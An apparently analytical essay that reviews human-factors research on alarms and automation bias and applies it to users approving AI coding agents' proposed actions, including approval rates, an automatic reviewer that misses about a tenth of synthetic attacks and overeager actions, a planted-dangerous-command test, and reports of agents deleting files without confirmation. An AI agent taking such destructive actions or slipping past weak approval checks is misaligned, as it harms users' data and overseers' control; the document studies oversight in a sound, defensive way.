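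*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two later studies that again combined graded alarms with checks. Changing the proportions of the different alerts did not affect performance, and when checks became more demanding, the graded alarm no longer had any benefit over the ordinary one. This is surprising, because people should need the grading more when they can't easily check. Perhaps they kept checking the warnings anyway, as people in the plant did when a check took 14 seconds. In that case, those with the graded alarm would have had little time left for other work.

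### More stages or a higher threshold

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether three grades of alert are better than two. Their 44 student participants couldn't check the raw data but knew the alerts' true positive predictive values (PPVs). The four-stage alarm split the 52 yellow warnings into 18 amber ones with a PPV of 0.5 and 34 yellow ones with a PPV of 0.18.

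Students with the four-stage alarm made the fewest wrong decisions, and those with the ordinary alarm made the most. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, not from fewer misses. With four stages, students responded on average to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow ones. They treated yellow almost like green, so the researchers wondered whether an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well.

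*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) added such an alarm to the comparison. It showed red only where the four-stage alarm would have shown red or amber, which gave it a PPV of 0.69. Sixty students took part, again with no cross-check available. The table shows the best expected result for each alarm, calculated from the number of true and false alerts at each stage.

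| Alarm | Lights per 100 containers | Best response without checking | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low threshold | 68 red, 32 green | ignore red | about 30 |
| Three-stage | 16 red, 52 yellow, 32 green | comply with red only | about 18 |
| Four-stage | 16 red, 18 amber, 34 yellow, 32 green | comply with red; amber makes no difference | about 18 |
| Ordinary, high threshold | 34 red, 66 green | comply with red | about 18 |

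The last three alarms can therefore produce equally good results, as long as a miss and a needless repair are equally bad, but people didn't use them equally well. With the high-threshold alarm, everyone complied with every red light and let every green one pass, so they all got the best possible result. With the four-stage alarm, 10 of 14 people ignored nearly all the yellow warnings and half responded to nearly all the amber ones, but the rest used other strategies. Only the four-stage and high-threshold alarms clearly improved people's ability to separate faulty containers from good ones, compared with the ordinary low-threshold alarm.

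The high-threshold alarm also led to the fewest misses, even though it shows a green light for about seven faulty containers in every 100, compared with one for the other alarms. People with the other alarms ignored so many true alerts that they missed more faults overall. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers will adopt such an alarm in most safety-critical work, since designers could be held responsible for the dangers it misses, and recommend the four-stage alarm as a compromise.

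None of these students could check the containers, and being able to check would change the comparison. The 34 yellow warnings include about six faulty containers that the high-threshold alarm marks as green. An operator with time to spare could find those six by checking 34 containers. With the high-threshold alarm, they would be among 66 green lights, which people would have little reason to check. Low-grade warnings that people would otherwise ignore can therefore be useful as a list of cases to check, if a miss is harmful enough to justify about six checks for each fault found.

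## When the raw data are ambiguous or are looked at without effect

Raw data are often harder to use than the heat image in the simulated plant, which was never wrong and was easy to read. A picture may be too blurred to show whether an alarm is true, or a person may open the right reading without noticing that it contradicts the alarm. In either case, someone can check an alarm and still respond wrongly.

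### Weighing an alarm against one's own judgement

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Günzler (2012) gave 60 students a task that resembled airport luggage scanning. As in Wiczorek and Meyer's later experiment, students looked for a 3, which stood for a threat, among nine blurred digits. Each picture had 39% of its pixels inverted and was shown for two seconds, and half the pictures contained a 3. In two of the four blocks, a red light ("threat") or a green light ("no threat") came on before each picture. Students gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, in the same amounts as in the later experiment, and they learned after each picture whether they had been right.

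Looking at the picture therefore took no extra effort, but it often left students unsure. The table shows their sensitivity in the earlier and later block of each kind, where 0 is chance.

| Lights | Picture only | Picture and light | Light only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour right 75% of the time, the other 90% | 0.98, then 1.41 | 1.64, then 1.46 | 1.93 |
| One colour right 95% of the time, the other 90% | 0.88, then 1.18 | 2.05, then 2.39 | 3.03 |

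Students would have done better to ignore the pictures and follow the lights. The weaker lights alone were right 81% of the time, while the students' sensitivity of 1.46 when using them corresponds to at most 77% correct answers. The stronger lights alone were right 92% of the time, compared with at most 88% for students using them. Once students had some practice, the weaker lights no longer improved their performance significantly.

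Extra information made the decisions worse because students gave it too much weight. Suppose a red light is right 90% of the time, and a student who has only the picture is right 70% of the time. When the light is red, the odds of a threat are 9 to 1. If the student doesn't see a 3 in the picture, the odds fall to about 4 to 1. A threat is still likely, so the student should answer "threat". Only an unusually clear picture justifies overruling the light. By this reasoning, someone who weighed every picture perfectly would be right about 84% of the time with the weaker lights, only slightly more often than the lights themselves.

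Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance and reliance by comparing how readily students answered "threat" with and without the lights. Students complied with a red light that was right 90% of the time, so seeing the picture didn't stop them from using the alarm. A green light that was also right 90% of the time affected their answers when the red light was right 95% of the time, but had no measurable effect when the red light was right only 75% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on its green light.

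The experiment doesn't show how compliance changes with the PPV, because the researchers kept the PPV at 0.9 wherever they analysed compliance. It is also a poor guide to how working baggage screeners behave, since real bags rarely contain a threat.

*Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (Rieger, Koob and colleagues, 2022) used a drift diffusion model to examine how an alarm influences this kind of judgement. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves up and down until it reaches one of two limits, one for each answer. An alarm can shift the starting point towards one limit, so a person needs less evidence for that answer, or it can change how quickly evidence builds up.

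People needed less evidence to agree with the alarm than to disagree with it, and evidence built up faster when the alarm was right than when it was wrong.

Needing less evidence to agree with an alarm is reasonable if the alarm is usually right. The students in the scanning task may have favoured the lights in this way, but less than the lights' record justified. The difference in speed is more worrying, because it may mean that people take in evidence less well when it contradicts the alarm. But if the alarm tended to be wrong in harder cases, people would have been slower in those cases even without an alarm.

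### Controllers with the traffic in view

Air traffic controllers always have raw data in front of them, and the radar picture is usually much clearer than a blurred digit. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft came too close together.

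Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. If false alerts made controllers ignore alerts, facilities with more false alerts should have had more missing or late responses to true ones. Wickens and colleagues found no such pattern. They also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert, as they did in the data Allendoerfer and colleagues examined.

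The radar picture is a plausible reason for this result, since a controller who has already seen the conflict doesn't need to trust the alert. But every controller had radar, so we can't tell from the records what would have happened without it. Controllers are also supposed to evaluate every alert without delay, which could keep them responding however unreliable the alerts have been. The comparison covers only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic or staffing. A change of path also doesn't prove that the controller was complying with the alert, because the change may have been planned anyway.

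A much less reliable alarm gives a stronger test. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that controllers in West African upper airspace received over 11 months. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged only two valid. The paper reports that 99.99% of the alerts were false, but 313 out of 315 is 99.4%, so the PPV is about 0.006.

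Most of these false alerts involved a single aircraft. The system received its position from both radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts, failed to match the two, and treated the aircraft as in conflict with itself. The error affected the display as well as the alarm, but a controller could see two labels for the same aircraft and recognise what had happened. Raw data can therefore expose a fault even when they come from the same faulty system as the alarm, if the fault leaves a visible sign.

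In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they simply suppressed them. Most reported checking even though an operator who had only this alarm would have good reason to ignore it. But the controllers were describing their own behaviour, and their duties may have influenced both what they did and what they were willing to admit. Checking also took effort, and 73% said the false alerts increased their workload.

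Diack and colleagues found no incident connected with a false or missed alert. This is weak evidence that the controllers coped well with the alarm, because only two alerts in 11 months were valid, which gave the controllers few chances to ignore a real conflict. They also had more accurate tools that warned them of conflicts earlier.

### Pilots with a traffic display

Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a display of nearby aircraft. A ring on the display marked the three-mile zone that other aircraft should not enter. An alert sounded or lit up when the system predicted a conflict, and pilots could also look at the traffic and judge for themselves. The alert produced as many misses as false alarms in the first experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second.

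The paper's abstract reports that compliance fell as the alert became more prone to false alarms, but the results are less clear. Average response times didn't differ significantly between the experiments. Pilots responded about a second later with the second alert when steering was easy, and there was weaker evidence of a delay with a graded version of the alert. With the ordinary version, compliance rose by the paper's own measure, which was how quickly pilots responded to true alerts.

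This was a weak test for a cry-wolf effect because pilots could hardly have noticed the difference in the ordinary alert's PPV between the two experiments. Calculated from the counts in the paper, it was 0.78 in the first and 0.72 in the second. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect could be larger with the much lower PPVs of some real systems. About half the aircraft in their task were on a conflicting path, far more than in real airspace.

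The pilots did better than their alert, unlike the students who looked for blurred digits. Their sensitivity was 1.89 in the first experiment and 3.38 in the second, compared with about 1.3 and 1.5 for the ordinary alert. The traffic display probably made the difference, because a conflict becomes easier to recognise as the aircraft get closer, and a pilot who waits a few seconds has better evidence than the alert was based on. This is an inference, since there was no comparison group without the display, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the large improvement between the experiments.

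Training can also keep people responding to an unreliable alarm. In *Alarm Relevance and Reliability* (Newlin, Bustamante and Bliss, 2008), 20 commercial pilots flew a simulated return trip between Washington Dulles and Boston, with 20 cabin-pressure alarms. Pilots carried out the established procedures whether the alarms were right 60% or 80% of the time, which the researchers attribute to their training. But if a miss is at least as bad as a needless response, responding to every alarm is the best strategy at both rates for a pilot who doesn't check the raw data. The same behaviour when only 10% of alarms were right would have been better evidence that training outweighs an alarm's record.

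### Checking the data and following wrong advice anyway

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, which also ran the plant experiments, recorded which raw data people checked by hiding each reading until they clicked on it. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a part failed, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault, such as a blocked valve. Students could accept the diagnosis and order the repair, or first check tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds when clicked.

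The researchers had worked out which readings a student needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis, and they compared these with the logged clicks to measure how complete each check was. They warned students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses, then observed what happened when it named the wrong fault.

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of participants followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that these participants had generally checked the aid too little, and that few people made the mistake after a complete check.

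Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found a much higher rate, with 74% of the 23 students they analysed following the wrong diagnosis. Earlier in the session, the students who followed it had opened about half of the relevant readings, while those who caught the error had opened 89%. But about a fifth of those who followed the diagnosis had opened everything they needed to prove it wrong.

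The 2012 paper reported more of these cases. In its first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

Judged by their clicks, these students would have seemed careful supervisors. While the aid was working correctly, they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. They were slightly less thorough when checks were longer, opening 97.6% of the readings when two were enough and completing 91.1% of the steps when they also had to try out control actions.

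Only the students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch suspected that the others had looked at the readings without taking them in. This doesn't show that taking longer prevents mistakes, because the students may have slowed down only after noticing something was wrong.

In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but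 couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the questions came immediately and only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble. Some students could have noticed the low flow, dismissed it and later given an answer that justified their decision. This group had only four people, so the evidence that they looked without noticing the low flow is just suggestive.

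| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the necessary readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey | 74% of 23 | about a fifth |
| Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, experiment 1 | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, experiment 2 | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 |

Based on these counts, at least 31% of complete checks failed in experiment 1 (11 of 35) and at least 6% in experiment 2 (5 of 82). These are minimums because we counted every student who caught the error (24 in experiment 1) as having made a complete check, and some may not have opened every reading.

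The difference between the two experiments may be due to how the students were prepared. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a conference paper on the second experiment, reports that students first had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid. In the first experiment, the final training test was a questionnaire. Half the students in the second experiment had also already seen the aid fail.

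Professionals make similar mistakes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid during simulated icing. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they had without it, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. In a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

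### What experience of failures changes

In experiment 2 of the 2012 paper, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 students followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.03), but it falls just short of significance with a standard correction for small samples (p ≈ 0.05). Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference.

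The early failure also made students check more thoroughly. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept this up even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. The researchers don't report whether the early failure also made students read more attentively, so we can't tell how much of the drop in errors came from opening more readings.

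People who experience one kind of failure don't seem to become more careful about other kinds. During training, Bahner and colleagues let half their students experience two faults that the aid failed to detect. When the aid later missed another fault, 18% of these students also missed it, compared with 80% of those who had only been told that the aid might fail. But the training had no effect on how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses, or on how many followed the one that was wrong. In an earlier study that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who experienced wrong diagnoses during training then checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

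*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about training: automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of weighing all the evidence, affects both novices and experts, and training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments support this conclusion for instructions, since students followed wrong diagnoses despite explicit warnings. For experience of failures, they support it only if "prevent" means "eliminate", since an early failure in experiment 2 seems to have reduced the errors considerably without eliminating them.

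These sessions lasted a few hours, while real operators may work with a reliable system for years. An operator who saw a planned failure during training might be much less alert by the time a real one occurred.

### When a check can fail

The earlier rule for when to check assumed that a check always reveals the truth. Suppose that a person who checks notices a false alarm only in a share s of cases and otherwise complies with it. As before, p is the PPV, F is the loss from a needless response and k is the loss from making a check. The average loss when checking is then:

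k + (1 − s)(1 − p) × F

In the earlier example, a miss cost 100, a needless response 20 and a check 5, and checking was worthwhile at PPVs between 0.05 and 0.75. If s is 0.7, about the highest value consistent with experiment 1 of the 2012 paper, the range narrows to about 0.10 to 0.64.

This calculation applies to someone who overlooks clear evidence. Ambiguous data can cause a further loss by leading a person to dismiss a true alarm. The students who overruled the red light because they couldn't find a 3 sometimes made this mistake.

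A check therefore helps only if the data clearly distinguish true alarms from false ones and the person takes in what they show. A faster check lowers k, but it doesn't make ambiguous data clearer or a hurried reader more attentive. Counting how often people open the data doesn't reveal s, since 11 students in experiment 1 opened everything they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. To measure s, an organisation would have to present some wrong alarms or diagnoses on purpose, as the researchers did, and count how many people catch them after checking.

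## Whether action details in an approval request work as raw data

A person who gets an approval request from an AI agent faces a choice much like the plant operator's.

### A deletion request as an alarm

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes the command `rm -rf ~/shop/uploads`. On Mac and Linux computers, this command deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The user should approve it if the folder contains only images that the shop's software can generate again, but refuse if it contains the only copies of customers' photos.

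| In the simulated plant | In the approval request |
|---|---|
| Red light | The request |
| Faulty container | An action the user would refuse if they knew its effects |
| PPV | The share of requests the user should refuse |
| Heat image | The action details, here the command and the folder |
| Rework without checking | Refuse unread |
| Let the container pass without checking | Approve unread |
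| Check, then decide | Read, then decide |
| Faulty container with a green light | A harmful action that runs without a request |

The last row is easy to overlook. Users who see no request assume that the agent is doing nothing that needs their attention, which is a form of reliance. In a forum thread about the code editor Cursor, *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, a reply confirmed a bug in which a protection setting for files outside the project folder applied to writes but not to deletions. The agent could therefore delete such a file without showing a request, so even careful users had nothing to check. A later reply reported a fix.

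A request is also a cruder alarm than the red light. The plant's sensor tested each container, whereas an agent's software often requests approval because of the type of action. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex requests approval before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need network access. The editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) requires approval by default for commands such as `rm` and `del`, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts for approval of every command longer than 10,000 characters, because the software can't fully analyse them. Rules like these flag many harmless actions along with harmful ones, as an alarm with a low threshold does.

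### Approving is the easy response

Ignoring an alarm takes no action, but a user who disregards the warning in a deletion request has to choose "Yes", which deletes the files and lets the agent continue. Doing nothing keeps the files safe but leaves the agent waiting, and the user presumably wants it to finish.

This could remove one of the things that made participants careful in the plant, where they hardly ever ignored a red light without checking it. They may have feared misses and been reluctant to go against the system, both of which would discourage ignoring a red light. With a deletion request, these two tendencies conflict, because approving it unread follows the agent's suggestion but risks a miss.

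A request may therefore feel more like a green light than a red one, because an agent that proposes an action has in effect recommended it. If one request in 200 is harmful, the recommendation is right 99.5% of the time. People in the plant almost never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time. By this comparison, most users would approve most requests unread. But a request interrupts the user and requires an answer, which the green light didn't, and we can't tell from the plant experiments how much difference an interruption makes.

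Designers can change which response takes the least effort. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews most actions in place of the user, but the terminal still prompts the user before a recognised `rm` command deletes a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. Anthropic explains that if the user doesn't answer within two minutes, the software refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so the user can refuse by doing nothing and the work continues.

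Refusing an action also disrupts the work less when the user can add a comment. In Claude Code's main conversation, a plain "No" stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, Anthropic says, the software passes it to the agent as the reason and the agent keeps working. The user can write "delete only the thumbnails", for example, instead of having to restart the task.

### What the details leave out

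The heat image showed the fault itself, but the command `rm -rf ~/shop/uploads` shows only which folder will be deleted. The user also needs to know what is in the folder, whether copies exist and whether deleting it helps with the task. These facts can differ between users, so two people could read the same command with equal care and rightly give different answers.

Some commands don't show what they will delete. In `rm -rf "$VAR"`, the target is whatever text the variable `VAR` holds when the command runs. By default, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code blocks such a command if the conversation it receives doesn't include the variable's value, because, as Anthropic notes, it can't determine what the command would delete. A person who sees only the same text can't either. A request to run `python cleanup.py` names a script without showing what it does.

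Other information can fill part of the gap. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code runs `git status`, which lists changes that the version-control system has not yet recorded. It then shows the automatic reviewer whether any such work would be lost. The command alone doesn't show this, and a person deciding about the same deletion would want to know it too.

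Knowing what they want gives users one advantage over the plant's operators. A shop owner may recognise the uploads folder immediately and need no further data. But after an hour of work, an agent may propose deleting a folder that it created and the user has never seen. The user then learns little from the path, however clearly the request displays it.

### How rare harmful requests are

At the lowest PPV in the plant, 10% of alarms were true. Probably far fewer than 10% of approval requests are harmful, although the only relevant figures come from an automatic reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have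 interrupted a user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven, about 1% of the 720.

The researchers call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the sandbox and the type of work. A denial also doesn't prove that an action was harmful, and some of the 713 approved actions may have been harmful. Still, the true share of harmful actions would have to be ten times the reviewer's figure to equal the plant's lowest PPV.

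The share of harmful requests also depends heavily on when the software requests approval. If Codex had requested it for all 10,000 actions in the snapshot, and those inside the sandbox were harmless, the seven denials would have been 0.07% of requests. The agent would have been just as dangerous, but the user would have had to read about 14 times as many requests for each harmful one.

Users also have trouble learning what share of requests is harmful, because they rarely get the kind of feedback that laboratory participants had. A user who wrongly approves deleting the uploads folder may not notice until a customer asks for a photo weeks later, and one who refuses a request may never find out whether it was harmful.

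Even with perfect feedback, users would be slow to learn how often requests are harmful. If one request in 200 is harmful, about 61% of users will see no harmful request among their first 100. If one in 1,000 is harmful, about 90% will see none. A user with a clean record of 100 approvals therefore can't tell which rate applies, although reading the action details is worth five times as much at the higher rate.

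### How long a request is worth reading

The rule for checking alarms can be adapted to approval requests by allowing for the chance that reading the action details won't reveal the harm. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, L the loss from approving a harmful one, k the effort of reading the details, and d the chance that reading them reveals the harm.

Approving unread loses p × L on average. Someone who reads first loses k, and also approves the harmful requests they fail to recognise, so their average loss is k + p(1 − d)L. Reading is better than approving unread only if:

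k < p × d × L

When d is 1, this matches the lower limit in the earlier rule. The rule's upper limit hardly matters here because it concerns alarms that are nearly always true.

In an invented example, one request in 200 is harmful and a harmful action destroys two hours of work. Approving every request unread would then lose an average of 36 seconds of work per request. If reading reveals the harm in 70% of harmful requests, it is worth spending up to 25 seconds reading each request. If the commands are so opaque that reading reveals the harm in only 10%, it is worth spending less than 4 seconds. The table shows how these limits change with the share of harmful requests if the loss stays at two hours.

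| Share of requests that are harmful | Longest worthwhile reading, d = 0.7 | Longest worthwhile reading, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 50 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 in 200 | 25 seconds | under 4 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 seconds | under 1 second |

Only the extra time that reading takes counts towards k, because the request interrupts the user whether or not they read it. The annoyance of being interrupted is a reason to send fewer requests, but it doesn't justify approving them unread.

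Refusing every request without reading it is rarely a good alternative. If one request in 200 is harmful, refusing everything is better than approving everything only if each needless refusal wastes less than about 36 seconds. That may be true when the agent quickly finds another way to do the task, but not when it stops and waits for new instructions.

The rule also assumes that readers never refuse a harmless request by mistake. If they do so 5% of the time, and each mistake takes two minutes to sort out, this adds about 6 seconds to the average time per request, since nearly all requests are harmless. The limit for the clear command then falls from 25 seconds to 19. For the opaque command, reading would do more harm than good even if it took no time, much as the students who examined blurry pictures did worse than the lights alone.

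A user who can't understand a command can also ask for a clearer one. In the example, raising d from 0.1 to 0.7 is worth up to about 22 extra seconds. Asking the agent to write the full path in place of `"$VAR"` could take less than that, and a designer could make the software do it automatically.

Two hours is a reasonable estimate of the loss when someone can redo the work, but not when the lost files are photos with no other copy. If losing them is as bad as losing 100 hours, it is worth spending up to 21 minutes reading a clear request and up to three reading an opaque one. The limits in the table are therefore averages over many requests, and a user shouldn't apply them equally to each one. A glance at the first word is often enough to distinguish `rm` from a command that only runs tests, so the user can save careful reading for `rm`.

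### What current products show

Action details come in several forms, which differ in how long they take to read and how often they reveal a problem. The makers' documentation discussed here doesn't include reading times or detection rates, so we can compare the forms only by what they contain.

Coding agents commonly show the exact command or its equivalent. Anthropic's example of a Claude Code prompt contains the command `npm test`, a short description ("Run the test suite") and a line stating that the command requires approval. Google says its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, shows users details of the tool and its arguments before it changes files or runs shell commands. For VS Code, Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells users to review the inputs and the "command, file, or destination" before choosing "Allow Once" or "Skip".

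A short command takes a few seconds to read, and d can be high if the target is a literal path that the user recognises. But d is much lower for a user who doesn't know what `-rf` means. Trębacz and colleagues report that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and attribute this to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both. More reading time helps with fatigue but does little for a user who can't interpret the command.

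The request also has to show the complete command. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user reported seeing only the first part of a command that joined several together. An AI support agent called this a known limitation, which is weak evidence that the problem was widespread. Affected users could not have spotted a deletion in the hidden part, however carefully they read the request.

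Complete details matter even more when one approval covers future actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the option would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve only the single action.

A plain-language summary is quicker to read than the exact command and easier for a beginner to understand. "Remove old uploads to free disk space" states the purpose, which helps the user judge whether the action fits the task, but it leaves out the folder and whether the deletion is permanent. A summary may also not match the action. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that a model can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong. Claude Code shows the summary next to the exact command, so a user who understands the command can check the summary against it.

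Some products also rate how dangerous an action is. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) announced risk assessments for terminal commands, and GitHub (2026) describes an experimental version with AI-generated risk levels and short safety explanations. Such a rating resembles a graded alarm more than raw data, because it indicates how worried to be without showing the evidence. It could still save time if it helps users focus their careful reading on the few risky commands. That depends on how often high ratings are right and how many harmful commands are rated low.

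For changes to a file, the software can show the old and new versions side by side. In Google's *Gemini CLI + VS Code*, this comparison fills the screen, and the user can edit the new version before accepting it. The comparison is nearly ideal raw data on what will change in the text, but it doesn't show how the changed program will behave. Larger changes also take longer to read. In the invented example, even if reading always revealed the harm, it would justify spending only 36 seconds, so someone with 300 changed lines would have to read more than eight lines a second.

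A file difference is less useful for the uploads folder. It can show that text or images will disappear, but the user needs to know whether anything important will be lost. A preview of effects would show this more directly. For example, it might show that the command will delete 2,140 files and identify the 12 that have no other copy. This could be quicker to read than a list of all the files and more likely to reveal the harm than the command itself.

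The `git status` check in Claude Code's auto mode provides one piece of such a preview, but the software gives the result to the automatic reviewer. Previews also have limits. The software may be unable to predict what a script will do without running it, and files can change between the preview and the deletion. For actions such as sending an email, the consequences depend on how other people respond.

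A user can also approve a whole plan in advance. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser, the plan lists the websites the agent will visit and its approach, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. A user who spends 30 seconds reading a plan for 20 actions spends 1.5 seconds per action. But the user can catch only harms that are visible at the start, which is presumably one reason the agent still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

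Cursor can require approval before the agent reads files outside the project folder, and show the full path and the reason for the approval request. This protection is off by default, so users have to turn it on. Users can see from the reason what to look for, which could reduce the time they spend reading the request while keeping the path visible.

Makers of AI agents sometimes restrict deletions instead of relying on users to read each request carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork, an agent for general computer work, requires the user to select "Allow" before it permanently deletes files. Claude in Chrome prohibits permanent deletions altogether, even if the user has approved them. A prohibition removes the risk of a careless approval but also blocks deletions that users want, so it suits a browser agent better than a coding agent that has to delete files it created.

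### Requests that reach the user after an automatic review

According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default, so many users won't see a request for each command. Codex still sends requests to the user by default, with automatic review as an option.

If an automatic reviewer handles the routine requests, the ones that reach the user should be more doubtful. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If half of the requests that reach a user should be refused, reading is worth up to 42 minutes in the earlier example, with d still at 0.7, so users would have good reason to read every request carefully.

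The drawback is that the reviewer makes mistakes. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which included irreversible operations, and 90.2% of synthetic attacks of all types, including destructive deletions. The researchers considered most of the missed attacks not serious enough to block. When the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful deletion, the user gets no request, so clear action details can't help.

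## Evidence on how people review an AI agent's proposed actions

Makers of AI agents have counted how often users approve the agents' requests. To measure how many harmful or mistaken actions people catch, researchers have to plant some, and they have done so in only a few experiments, most of them small.

### How often users approve, refuse or switch off requests

The fullest figures come from one company, Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

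Many users also arrange to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which skips requests, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These users resemble the anaesthetists who switched off their alarms, although a narrow rule for a harmless command can sensibly save time.

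People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a company study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. In a summary by jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. This doesn't prove that experienced users pay more attention, because someone who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. A repost of the study, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also cautions that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been setting up the product the way they liked.

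*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let all actions run without an approval request. In 31, the request told them too little about what the command would do. The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but damage reports can't show how often people approve uninformative requests without harm.

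### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. Careful users could produce the same rate, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A user who refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% overall. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only 3% of the harmful ones.

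The higher rejection rate for plans isn't conclusive, because people can reject a sound plan when they would prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command that runs tests. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or that the company counted different requests.

### Catching a planted dangerous command

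In a more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If 1% of requests are harmful and ordinary users refuse those at the testers' rate, more than 95% of users' refusals would be of harmless requests.

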